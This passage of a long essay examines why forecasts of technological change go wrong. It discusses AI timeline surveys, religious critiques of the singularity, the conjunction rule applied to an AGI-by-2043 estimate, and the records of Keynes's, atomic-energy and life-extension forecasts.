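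Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. More than a third of the 95 predictions they collected put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the forecaster's work seem important now, and he can retire before anyone can prove him wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. In Armstrong's recount, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on general-purpose AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The difference could reflect wishful thinking, but people who expect such machines soon are also more likely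 to choose to work on them. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* treats that kind of selection as a worse problem than forecasters' supposed preference for dates within their own lifetimes.

### Promises that raise money

Sociologists who study new technologies have an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's private hopes. In the sociology of expectations, as they call it, a forecast is both a belief about the future and a way to get things done. A laboratory that wants money for a new battery has to say what the battery will do. Its promise brings in a grant, and other laboratories join in because of the grant. In the 1990s, the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how such promises become requirements. Once a funder has written the promised performance into its targets, a laboratory that gives a lower and more honest figure seems to be falling behind.

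Forecasts can become too optimistic even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose a machine will take ten years to build, and ten teams estimate the time honestly. Their estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of three. If a funder backs the team with the shortest estimate, that estimate will on average be about five and a half years. The public then reads about the funded project, and so sees the most optimistic of ten honest estimates.

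Etzler and Keely both needed other people's money, and AI companies today have an interest in making large promises. But Jenner had a financial interest too. In 1802, a year after he forecast the end of smallpox, Parliament granted him £10,000 for his discovery. A financial motive is a good reason to have someone else check the figures, as other doctors did with the vaccine, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

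The 2022 forecasting tournament shows why it is hard to discount insiders' forecasts by a fixed amount. The experts were too optimistic about climate technology, as the sociologists would expect if the experts had absorbed their own field's promises. But they were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about AI, and there they were closer to the truth. Marking down the more enthusiastic group would have improved a reader's forecasts about hydrogen and worsened those about AI.

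### The rapture of the nerds

The best-known attack on the motives of technological forecasters compares them with religious believers. Its usual target is the singularity, a supposed future point when machines improve themselves so quickly that life changes beyond recognition. Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* mocked it as the Rapture for nerds, and the joke became popular, usually as "the rapture of the nerds". Some Protestants believe that at the Rapture, Christ will take the faithful up to heaven.

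First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011) appeared on 20 May, the day before the radio preacher Harold Camping expected the Rapture. His date passed without incident. The article points out that both events are supposed to happen at a specific moment, that belief in both rests on hope for things unseen, and that many people who expect the singularity also expect to become more or less immortal. The first resemblance hardly matters, since an eclipse also happens at a specific moment.

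Scholars have made the comparison more soberly. Tirosh-Samuelson's *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* applies it to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings with technology. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein finds deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology industry. Epstein's teacher, an atheist rabbi, liked to say he had never said there wouldn't be a God in the future.

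Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued for judging such beliefs by their appearance in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words. He imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their argument seems unanswerable. If only the argument counted, the listener should join them, but he also sees people in beads who live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in his experience tells him that they are a cult. Cegłowski thinks that people who fear superintelligent machines also look bad from the outside. He says they believe in an all-powerful being, feel great urgency, need money, and hope to live forever in four separate ways.

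This seems to conflict with the earlier point that once an argument has been checked, the impression a forecast makes adds no further evidence. Cegłowski's answer depends on how well the listener can check the argument. He cites Scott Alexander, who as a young man read one crackpot history after another and found each convincing until he read the next. If a listener is convinced by 95% of good arguments about UFOs and 90% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio when an argument convinces him is about 1.06. He has learned almost nothing about whether the argument is good, so he should still rely on the robes. An astronomer who is much better at spotting the bad arguments can give the robes less weight.

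The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI and so has a stake in the matter, answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response likewise holds that if the arguments for a claim are good, its cranky appearance no longer counts against it. Many people have wrongly thought that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost money. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, but medicine can do it. MIRI adds that its concerns look respectable even from the outside, and lists well-known AI researchers to support this.

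Another problem with using religion to explain the belief is that critics apply the explanation to opposite predictions. Most people who speak of the rapture of the nerds are attacking a hope, but Cegłowski is attacking a fear. In his account, the machine is God if the programmers get it right and the Devil if they don't. Desirability bias could explain why people expect paradise, but it can't easily explain why they expect a machine to kill them. If religious instinct explains both, then it fits whatever the believer predicts.

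Cegłowski also compared AI risk to string theory because it was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the line ten years later but left out "given our current technology". The omission matters because the technology has changed. Researchers now give AI systems goals and tools and watch whether they stay within their instructions, so at least part of the question can be tested.

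### Faith, eugenics and the genetic fallacy

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made a more careful comparison with religion in their 2012 paper "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic". A fideist believes on faith, without claiming to have an argument. They concluded that nobody had supported the singularity with a sound chain of reasoning or good evidence from observation. By that standard, they said, its believers were worse off than Christian thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz, who at least offered arguments for God. They added that this didn't show the singularity would never happen.

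Unlike a list of resemblances, their paper depends on whether the arguments available in 2012 were any good, so someone who disagrees can point to a better argument or to evidence that has appeared since. If the paper was right, a reader in 2012 should have returned to the probability he gave the singularity before hearing from its believers, which could still have been very low.

In a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build human-level AI through seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the old prejudices persist in these movements, and that the promise of utopia helps companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing. If they are right, that matters a great deal for deciding who should build such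 machines, or whether anyone should, but it doesn't show whether anyone can. An idea can work even if it has bad origins. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which is still sound.

Gebru and Torres also argue that human-level AI has no agreed definition, so nobody can test it for safety the way engineers test a bridge. This argument does concern the forecast, because without an agreed definition people can't agree on whether the forecast has come true.

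Defenders of utopian-sounding forecasts say that rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene is ring-shaped from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical ideas, but other chemists could test this one against the compounds that benzene forms. Steven Kaas defended the singularity in a blog post titled "Rapture of the Nerds, Not", and MIRI makes the point with the saying that being paranoid doesn't mean nobody is out to get you.

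But where a claim came from does matter when there is no other reason to believe it. If Kekulé's dream of a snake had been the only support for the benzene ring, chemists would have been right to ignore the idea. The fallacy is to treat the dream as evidence against the ring.

### Which past cases count

Cegłowski's comparison can also be read as a claim about base rates. Prophets have often announced the end of the world or the start of a perfect one. If a forecast of superintelligent machines belongs with these millenarian prophecies, the base rate for its coming true is close to zero. MIRI replies that turning points do happen, citing the economist Robin Hanson, who names four earlier ones: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, the invention of agriculture and the rise of industry.

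The choice of past forecasts for comparison can lead two people to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose one listener starts from 100 failed prophecies. A common rule for a record without successes is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next prophecy a 1 in 102 chance of coming true. Another listener starts from Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, of which about 45% came true. Both then see fairly strong evidence for a new forecast, ten times as likely to appear if the forecast is true as if it is false. The first listener ends up giving the forecast a 9% chance of coming true, and the second gives it 89%.

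Neither Cegłowski's class nor Hanson's gives a proper base rate. People call a prophecy millenarian partly because it failed. Jenner's promise to rid mankind of smallpox came true, and nobody calls it millenarian. Hanson's class has the opposite defect, because his four turning points all happened and nobody forecast them. A reference class for forecasts of technological revolutions would have to include forecasts of revolutions that never came.

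A fairer way to choose is by how the forecaster arrived at his date. While Thoreau was making fun of Etzler in 1843, thousands of Americans were waiting for the Second Coming because of William Miller, a farmer and preacher from New York State. Miller took the 2,300 days mentioned in the Book of Daniel to mean years and counted from 457 BC, which brought him to about 1843. His followers later settled on 22 October 1844. Miller would have got the same result whether or not the world was about to end, so his calculation was no evidence that it would. Etzler's figures at least depended on how hard the wind blows, which is why Thoreau could find a mistake in them.

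Kurzweil bases his forecast of a singularity in 2045 on trends in computing rather than on scripture, so it belongs with other long-range forecasts that extend a trend. It could still be badly wrong. Few such forecasts have come true close to their date, though those about computers did better than most.

### Forecasts that nobody wants

If wishful thinking were the main problem with utopian forecasts, gloomy ones should do better. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected forecasts of climate catastrophe. According to a university summary of their work, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they found 79 made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 had been wrong.

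Hardly anyone wants ecosystems to collapse, so desirability bias can't explain this record, but promotion might. About 43% of the predictions included no mention of uncertainty about the date, and these tended to have more search results. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. The search results may partly reflect fame, since newspapers report what famous people say whether or not they sound certain. But if confident dates do attract attention, the public will mostly hear from non-scientists, who have the least reason to be confident.

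The 11 predictions from before 2000 put climate catastrophe an average of 22 years ahead, and the 68 later ones an average of 21. Many people have placed human-level AI at about the same distance. People don't hope to live to see a climate catastrophe, so forecasters probably choose dates about twenty years away more because they sound urgent and are safe from early disproof than because the forecasters want to be there.

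The rule used above for failed prophecies would give the next dated prediction of this kind a chance of 1 in 50, but a score of 0 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it looks. The predictions aren't independent, because a few people made several of them, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who has been predicting environmental collapse since 1970. Some were also deadlines for action rather than dates for the collapse itself, as when the future King Charles said in 2009 that the world had 96 months to avert an irretrievable collapse. A warning may also fail to come true because people acted on it.

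Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can only observe apocalyptic forecasts when they fail. This is true of a forecast that everyone will die, since nobody would be left to see it come true. It doesn't excuse a failed forecast of famine or dying forests, because many people would have survived to see those happen.

Fischbeck thinks the underlying climate science has many solid results, but he objects to the leap from a change in the climate to its consequences for people, who can build sea walls, move or cut emissions. Etzler's readers could have made a similar complaint, because he went straight from the power of the wind to a world without labour. In both cases, a physical forecast that can be checked with instruments makes a social forecast seem more credible, but the social forecast needs its own support.

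It can still be sensible to study the worst cases. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had dangerously neglected the possibility of climate change causing societal collapse or even human extinction. Pielke replies in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* that research already emphasises extreme scenarios. They disagree about how researchers should spend their time, and a person can think a scenario is worth studying without thinking it likely.

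So a dark forecast deserves some of the same suspicion as a bright one. Readers have reason to discount it if it reached them because it was dramatic, or if it needs many things to go wrong by a certain date, though not for wishful thinking. These reasons apply very little to a forecast that the sea will rise by half a metre this century, but they apply strongly to a forecast that the rise will end civilisation by 2045.

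## Forecasts that promise many things at once

A forecast that rising seas will end civilisation by 2045 can't be more probable than a forecast that the seas will rise, because the first can't come true without the second. This illustrates the conjunction rule, that two claims together are never more probable than either one alone. The rule also applies to pleasant forecasts, which is why a promise as complete as Etzler's deserves extra doubt.

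To find the probability of two claims together, multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second, assuming that the first is true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If a forecast's claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the others, the probability that all of them come true is the product of their individual probabilities. For ten independent claims that are each 90% likely, that is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, even though nine of the ten will come true on average. A listener can therefore consider each claim likely and still expect at least one to fail.

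If ten conditions each have a 90% chance of success but aren't independent, the probability that all ten succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if they always succeed or fail together. It is 0% if each one fails in a different tenth of the possible futures, because then at least one fails in every future.

### The invasion of Poland

People often find a forecast more believable when it contains more. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would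 suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted himself. The second group may have had an advantage, since their question included a way for relations to break down. But if an invasion of Poland was a likely enough cause, the first group should have thought of it too, and their 0.14% was too low. Students made a similar error when they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

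In another experiment, each student estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second group is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. That share fell to 31% when Tversky and Kahneman first asked for the percentage of men over 55, to 25% when they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% when they made both changes.

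The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people don't show these biases when they judge frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgements of frequency can be badly biased too. The heart-attack results partly support both sides, since counting men helped a great deal but a quarter of the students still answered wrongly.

Details are persuasive when they supply a cause. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky worries about futurists who write "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories", and about readers who accept many unsupported claims at once because a few in the middle sound strong. So a forecast can promise far too much without looking utopian. A history of the next century in which each event causes the next may seem sober, and a reader who relies on his sense of the absurd won't notice how many things have to go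 right.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

Multiplying the steps is the obvious remedy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They were entering a contest run by Open Philanthropy, and they used its demanding definition, roughly an AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten steps and estimated the probability of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded:

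| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% |
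| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1% and the last five to about 38%, so the product of all ten is 0.4%. None of the ten looks extreme, and their geometric average is 58%. If that average were 79%, the product would be about 10%.

Critics objected that this was a case of the "multiple-stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for a way of making almost anything look improbable. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three complaints. People estimate the probability of later stages without properly imagining that the earlier ones have succeeded. They forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can drive the total towards zero by adding stages.

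Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplied out to roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. His win alone doesn't prove that 2% was too low, but the stages were plainly not independent.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a candidate is very popular with his party's voters. If he is, he has a 95% chance of passing each of six stages, and if he isn't, he has only a 31% chance. Someone who doesn't know whether he is popular should give him about a 50% chance at any single stage. Multiplying six 50% chances together gives 1.6%, but his chance of passing all six is about 22%, because the same popularity helps him at every stage. Once he has passed three, he is probably popular, and his chance of passing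 the fourth is about 90%.

The smallpox campaign shows how a list can leave out an alternative route. In 1967 its planners aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in countries where the disease was endemic. Workers then found that they could often stop the disease by tracing outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them, even where far fewer people had been vaccinated. A sceptic who gave mass vaccination a 20% chance of success and thought it was the only way would have put the chance of eradication at 20% at most. Adding an independent second method with a 30% chance would have raised that maximum to 44%.

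Kaufman had good reason to defend multiplying probabilities. Yudkowsky had also attacked his estimate for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because computers would have to be very cheap and powerful for anyone to reach that step. He also points out that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of each step to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and that this works better than guessing the total. But businesses can count how many people complete each step, and nobody can do that for AGI in 2043.

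Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used conditional probabilities too, so the objection is mainly that they didn't adjust them enough. Much of their concern about war involved Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But their probability of war is conditional on the world otherwise being on course for a huge increase in chip production, and such a world would probably depend less on Taiwan.

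Their list also includes five things that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. AGI could come sooner because of a race between governments, an investment boom, or an AI that is expensive to run but good enough at research to make the missing discoveries. One critic suggested giving each of these a 5% chance of bringing AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have come later. Together they would raise the total probability from 0.4% to more than 14%. The 5% figure is a guess, and it may be far too high if AGI would otherwise arrive decades after 2043. But even at 1% each, the total would be about 3%.

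By late 2026, several of the ten steps look different. The 60% for algorithms looks cautious. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists, among other developments, OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Disproving a conjecture is still a long way from doing nearly all valuable work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated self-driving cars as a sign of how slowly machines learn in the physical world. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although this took many years and billions of dollars. Technology companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, which makes the step on chips and electricity more likely. Robots have changed less, and no company sells one that can do most physical jobs.

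The steps on regulation and delay may have become less likely. 80,000 Hours also lists a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. The statement doesn't delay anything by itself, but few people in 2023 would have expected so many employees of these companies to sign one.

If a reader raises the first five estimates to 85%, 70%, 40%, 60% and 60%, and lowers the two for regulation and AI-caused delay to 60% and 80%, the total becomes about 2.5%, six times the original. Another reader could choose equally reasonable numbers and get 10%. The multiplication is useful mainly because it shows which steps readers disagree about. A low total doesn't mean that AI will have little effect by 2043, because an AI that did all office work but couldn't repair a roof wouldn't meet the contest's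 definition.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The most common harmful combination is a capability forecast with a social forecast. If the capability forecast is well supported, listeners tend to believe the social one too. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* combines the two when it moves from cures for disease to peace and better government.

A social forecast usually depends on a technological capability arriving first, so by the conjunction rule it can't be more probable than the arrival of that capability alone. This may help explain why Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein did better with predictions about technology alone than with those that also involved the economy or culture.

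The British economist John Maynard Keynes made a forecast of this kind in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and he imagined people sharing the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". The predicted rise in living standards seemed far-fetched during a slump, but it required growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year, and Keynes explained how compound growth in capital could produce it.

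Keynes was right about income. By 2024, output per person in the United States was about seven times its 1929 level, according to official figures. Historical estimates for Britain put the increase since 1930 at between four and five times. Keynes had assumed no important wars or population growth, but the Second World War began in 1939, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. A sceptic who had multiplied the forecast's probability by a low probability for each condition would have been too pessimistic about income, because neither condition turned out to be necessary.

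Working hours have fallen much less. A full-time week in Britain was about 47 hours around 1930 and is now between 36 and 37, so it has fallen about a third of the way to fifteen hours. In Germany, which has some of the shortest working hours in the developed world, the average worker puts in about 1,340 hours a year. That is 26 hours a week, even with part-time workers and holidays included in the average.

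Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week looks more accurate if we average paid work over all of adult life. Someone who works 36 hours a week for 46 weeks a year from the age of 21 to 65, and lives to 82, averages about 22 hours of paid work a week from the age of 18. Much of the extra leisure has gone into education and retirement. But 22 hours is still nearly 50% more than Keynes predicted, and his forecast was about the length of the working week rather than the length of retirement.

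Each of Keynes's two forecasts also makes the other harder to achieve, since people can use higher productivity to earn more or to work less. For income to rise four to eight times while the week fell from 47 hours to fifteen, each hour of work would have to produce roughly 12 to 25 times as much, if the same share of the population worked. British productivity has grown far less than that. He may have meant only that people could reach such incomes if they kept working as before, in which case they would have to give up much of the gain to get the shorter week. If full-time British workers cut their week to fifteen hours today and produced no more per hour, average income would be less than twice its 1930 level, about what it was in the late 1960s.

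It is harder to say why they haven't made that trade. Keynes distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the need to feel superior to others, which he thought might be insatiable. Employers also set hours, and average income is a poor guide to what a low-paid worker can afford to give up. We can't tell from the figures for hours how much each of these matters, but they show that a forecaster can be right about how much people will be able to produce and still be wrong about how they will use that capacity.

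### Atomic energy from Soddy to Strauss

The chemist Frederick Soddy had discovered with Ernest Rutherford that radioactive elements turn into other elements. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), he wrote that a race able to transmute matter could "transform a desert continent, thaw the frozen poles", and turn the whole world into a Garden of Eden. Nobody knew how to release the energy in atoms at will, but scientists knew from radium that it was there. In this respect Soddy had the kind of indication that Malthus demanded.

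The capability arrived within about thirty years. Physicists and chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and a team in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942. The Garden of Eden needed a good deal more. Engineers would have to build plants cheaply, governments would have to permit them, and somebody would have to want a desert continent transformed enough to pay for it. (The Arctic is in fact thawing, but that is mostly the work of coal, oil and gas.)

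In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same passage he promised an end to great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives. Electricity never became that cheap, but flying has become fast and very safe, and famines have become rarer, though they still happen. Neither of these improvements owed much to atomic energy, so the failure of the electricity forecast was no reason to doubt the others.

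Electricity would be too cheap to meter only if the whole supply cost so little that measuring each house's use wasn't worth the trouble. Nuclear fuel is cheap for the energy it releases, but the price of electricity also has to cover the power station, its staff and the wires. In the United States, generation accounts for only about three-fifths of what customers pay, according to the Energy Information Administration, so even free generation would leave about two-fifths of the bill.

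The stations turned out to be expensive. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. In 2025 the investment bank Lazard put the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants at 14 to 22 cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with 4 to 8 cents for large solar farms, not counting the cost of supplying power when the sun isn't shining. Strauss was closer to the truth about the cost of running reactors than about the cost of building them, since old plants whose construction is paid off can run for about 3 cents a kilowatt-hour.

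Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at more than 17% in the 1990s and is now about 9%. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, but Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Supporters of nuclear power blame excessive regulation for much of the cost, while critics blame the difficulty of building large and complicated plants. A physicist in 1909 could have been quite sure about the energy in the atom without knowing what electricity made from it would cost.

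### Taking a forecast apart

A forecast that promises many things should first be split into claims that could each turn out false. Take the pill against tooth decay again, and suppose that its promoters now also say it will halve visits to the dentist by 2040. A reader might give it these chances:

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true |
|---|---|
| The pill works | 20% |
| Regulators approve it and a company sells it at an ordinary price | 70% |
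| Most people take it | 60% |
| Visits to the dentist fall by half | 50% |

Multiplying these numbers gives about 4%. The first has to be estimated from trials, and the others from evidence about regulators, patients and dentists, such as how many people took earlier preventive medicines and how many dental visits are unrelated to decay.

The reader should check each link between the claims separately. If the pill works, approval should be much more likely than it looks today, so she has to assume that it works before choosing the 70%. She should also ask whether one cause could affect several steps. A pill that tasted terrible might pass its trials and still go unused, while a pill with no side effects would do better with both regulators and patients.

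Then she should look for other ways visits could fall by half, such as a vaccine or a much better machine for cleaning teeth at home. If she thinks there is a 3% chance of this happening without the pill, then visits have about a 7% chance of falling by half, although the promoters' full story still has only a 4% chance. She can compare the 7% with a direct guess at the chance that visits fall by half. If her direct guess was 30%, she may have left out another way it could happen, or the promoters' story may have persuaded her to guess too high.

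She also shouldn't apply the 4% to the pill itself. An investor who wants to know whether the pill will prevent decay should start from 20%, even if he thinks the promise about dentists is nonsense.

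## Forecasts of longer life, from 1793 to 2026

In 1793 William Godwin forecast longer life as part of a promise nearly as complete as Etzler's. He imagined a future without war, crime, government, disease or melancholy, and asked why man might not "one day be immortal". The French mathematician Condorcet made a similar forecast, published in 1795, in more careful terms. Malthus attacked Godwin's forecast in 1798. Sceptics still call such forecasts utopian, although the average life in rich countries is now more than twice as long as it was then.

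The promise of longer life, like the one about tooth decay, has to be split up before anyone can judge it. It can mean that the average life will get longer. Demographers measure this by life expectancy at birth, the average age that newborns would reach if the death rate at every age stayed as it is. It can also mean that the longest lives will get longer, so that somebody eventually reaches 130. Or it can mean that life has no assignable limit, so that nobody can name an age that people will never pass, though this still falls short of immortality.

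### What Godwin and Condorcet claimed

Godwin was the founder of philosophical anarchism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000). He brought up long life in answer to the worry that a happy society would have too many people. He suggested that long-lived people would lose interest in sex and stop having children.

Godwin expected the mind to lengthen life. He said that a man who walks twenty miles half-heartedly arrives exhausted, but that he arrives fresh if he has a purpose he cares about. He argued that cheerfulness, clear thinking and kindness keep the body young, and that if the mind has a little power over the body now, it might one day have far more. He admitted that this was conjecture about the distant future, and that people would have to learn to live without sleep before they could escape death. He also said that his main argument didn't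 depend on it.

Godwin soon retreated from the idea of immortality. In the 1798 edition of *Political Justice*, he called it "idle to talk of the absolute immortality of man", but still thought the intellect might prolong life beyond any limit we can assign. In a footnote he distinguished his view from those of Francis Bacon and Condorcet, who had relied on improvements in human skill rather than on the direct power of the mind.

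Condorcet wrote *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution, and died in a prison cell the year before it came out. In the last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he predicted that people would live longer on average because medicine, food and housing would improve and extreme poverty and extreme wealth would end. He expected medicine to eventually end contagious disease, so that people would die only from unusual accidents or slow decay. The time before that decay would have no assignable limit, though he said that man would certainly not become immortal.

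Condorcet wrote that an indefinite increase in the length of life could mean two things. The length of life might keep rising towards a ceiling without ever passing it, or it might eventually pass any number anyone could name. He said nobody yet knew which. Suppose the average life starts at 40 years and gains half of the remaining distance to 100 every century. It will be 70 after one century and 85 after two, but it will never pass 100. If it instead gains one year a century, it will be only 42 after two centuries, but it will pass 100 after 6,000 years and 1,000 after 96,000. Rapid early progress therefore doesn't show that there is no limit.

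### Malthus's objections

Malthus accepted that the average length of life varied with climate, food and habits. But he saw no sign of any lasting increase since the beginning of recorded history, and he thought a forecast was worthless without such a sign. He answered the objection that the world was still young by saying that one might as well predict that the moon would hit the earth tomorrow.

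He was right about the record. Historians have since estimated from parish registers that English life expectancy varied between roughly 28 and 42 years from the mid-sixteenth century to 1800, with no lasting rise. But the records of the longest lives were misleading in his day. The inscription on Thomas Parr's grave in Westminster Abbey, for example, gives his age as 152, which nobody now believes.

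But there was more evidence available in 1798 than the record of past averages. Plague had disappeared from western Europe after an outbreak in Marseille in 1720. In the 1760s the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had calculated that eliminating smallpox would raise life expectancy from about 26 and a half years to nearly 30. This was the kind of indication that Malthus demanded, and it supported Condorcet's forecast of a longer average life, though it didn't show how long people could live if no disease killed them first.

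The main argument of Malthus's book gave him another reason to doubt that the average lifespan would keep rising. He thought that if conditions improved, people would have more children until food ran short again. He underestimated how much food farmers would produce and overestimated how many children people would choose to have. So his mistake about the average came mostly from his theory of population, and he could have made it even with a perfect understanding of the human body.

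His next objection, that a limit can exist even if nobody can say where it is, has lasted much better. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and legs, and believed they could breed them as small as they pleased. If that were true, the heads and legs would eventually vanish. Malthus couldn't say how small they would get, but he was sure they would never be as small as a rat's. Likewise, nobody could claim to have seen the finest possible carnation, but no gardener would ever grow one the size of a large cabbage.

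Malthus's argument is a good one against anyone who infers unlimited progress from some progress, as Godwin did when he concluded from the mind's small power that its power was boundless. It is less damaging to Condorcet, who had left open whether nature had set a limit. It also can't show how close a limit is. Malthus could safely say that no carnation would grow as large as a cabbage because that size is so far beyond any carnation. Anyone using the argument against a forecast of longer life has to name an age that people won't reach, and the risk of being wrong is much greater for a low age than for a high one.

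Malthus also disputed Godwin's mechanism. If a strong motive really kept the walker fresh, doubling it would let him walk another twenty miles, and doubling it again would take him further still. Malthus argued that the distance would in the end depend on the man's muscles. He thought the motive merely distracted the man from his tiredness, just as writing made Malthus forget a toothache that he assumed was getting no better. He also pointed out that women lived longer than men on average, although their education led fewer of them to strenuous intellectual work, and that a retired townsman pottering in his garden might live as long as a philosopher. This evidence was rough, but anyone could check it in 1798, and none of it supported Godwin.

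Finally, Malthus thought "the longing of the soul after immortality" had led Godwin and Condorcet to invent a substitute for the Christian promise of eternal life, which both had given up. Condorcet's last page gives this some support, since he describes contemplating mankind's future as a refuge from his persecutors. But he was in hiding and expected the longer lives to come centuries later, so he can't have hoped to benefit from them himself. Malthus, a clergyman, also argued that the resurrection of the dead was far more probable than immortality on earth. If a longing for immortality counted against a belief, it would count against his belief in resurrection too.

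Malthus gave arguments against the forecast rather than relying on how absurd it looked. He expected many readers to think that arguing against "so absurd a paradox" was a waste of time, but he thought that able men who are merely ignored tend to conclude that the world isn't ready for them.

### Why the average rose so much

According to Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits*, early human life expectancy was probably around 25 years, and by 1900 it had reached about 50 in the most fortunate countries. World life expectancy is now about 73, more than forty years higher than in 1800, according to *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (Economics from the Top Down, 2026).

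Much of this increase came from saving children. If three of ten people die soon after birth and the others die at 30, 40, 50, 60, 65, 70 and 85, the average age at death for all ten is 40. If the three babies instead live as long on average as the other seven, the average rises to about 57, even though nobody ages more slowly and the oldest person still dies at 85. The old average was also a poor description of anyone's life, since only one of the ten died at 40.

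The example also shows why further gains get harder to make. Saving one of the babies adds nearly six years to the average of the ten, while giving the 85-year-old another five years adds only half a year. Once hardly any babies die, few gains as large as the first are left.

Older people benefited too. Death rates from heart disease and strokes have fallen greatly since the 1960s, and the longest lives have become somewhat longer. In Sweden, which has kept excellent records since 1861, the highest age at death rose from about 101 in the 1860s to about 108 in the 1990s. Demographers attribute most of this rise to lower death rates after age 70.

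The record for the longest verified life has stood since 1997, when Jeanne Calment of France died at 122. Nobody since has reached 120. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* notes that researchers still disagree about whether her age is close to a natural limit. A single record can't settle the question, because even without a fixed limit, people who live to 120 would be so rare that decades could pass between them.

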